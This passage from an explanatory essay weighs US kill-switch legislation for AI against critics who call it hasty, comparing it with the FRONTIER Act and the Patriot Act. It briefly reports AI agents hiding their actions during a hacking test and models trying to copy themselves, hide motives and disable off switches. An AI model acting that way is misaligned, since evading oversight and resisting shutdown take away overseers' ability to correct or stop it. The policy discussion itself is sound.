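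People can also see a serious warning and blame something else. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that OpenAI's system was directed to do something, did it, and found software vulnerabilities along the way. On that view, the answer is to repair the software. The view has some support, because the agents were taking a hacking test, but it leaves out their attempts to hide what they had done, which a software repair would not address. Not all legislators have accepted it. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, finds that fear of developers losing control of their models is behind proposals from both parties.

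Thierer also objects that frightened legislators write bad rules. He expects companies to do only what a compulsory standard requires instead of competing to be safer. Reason blames slow approvals for the weakness of the American commercial drone industry. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. They suspect the companies' finances may be the real reason for talk of a slowdown. The June export controls show that existing law can take a model off the market, but they would work poorly against a model that a company used only internally.

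The Kill Switch Act supports some of the worry about haste, because its exemption for structured testing might cover the attack that prompted the bill. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* adds that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable off switches, so a switch may not work when officials need it. The FRONTIER Act, which went through a public draft first, has better safeguards against wrongful orders.

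However, a ready draft does not always prevent haste. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly by drawing on proposals for surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought for years. Many members had little time to read the final text. Congress set some of the powers to expire, but later Congresses repeatedly renewed most of those.
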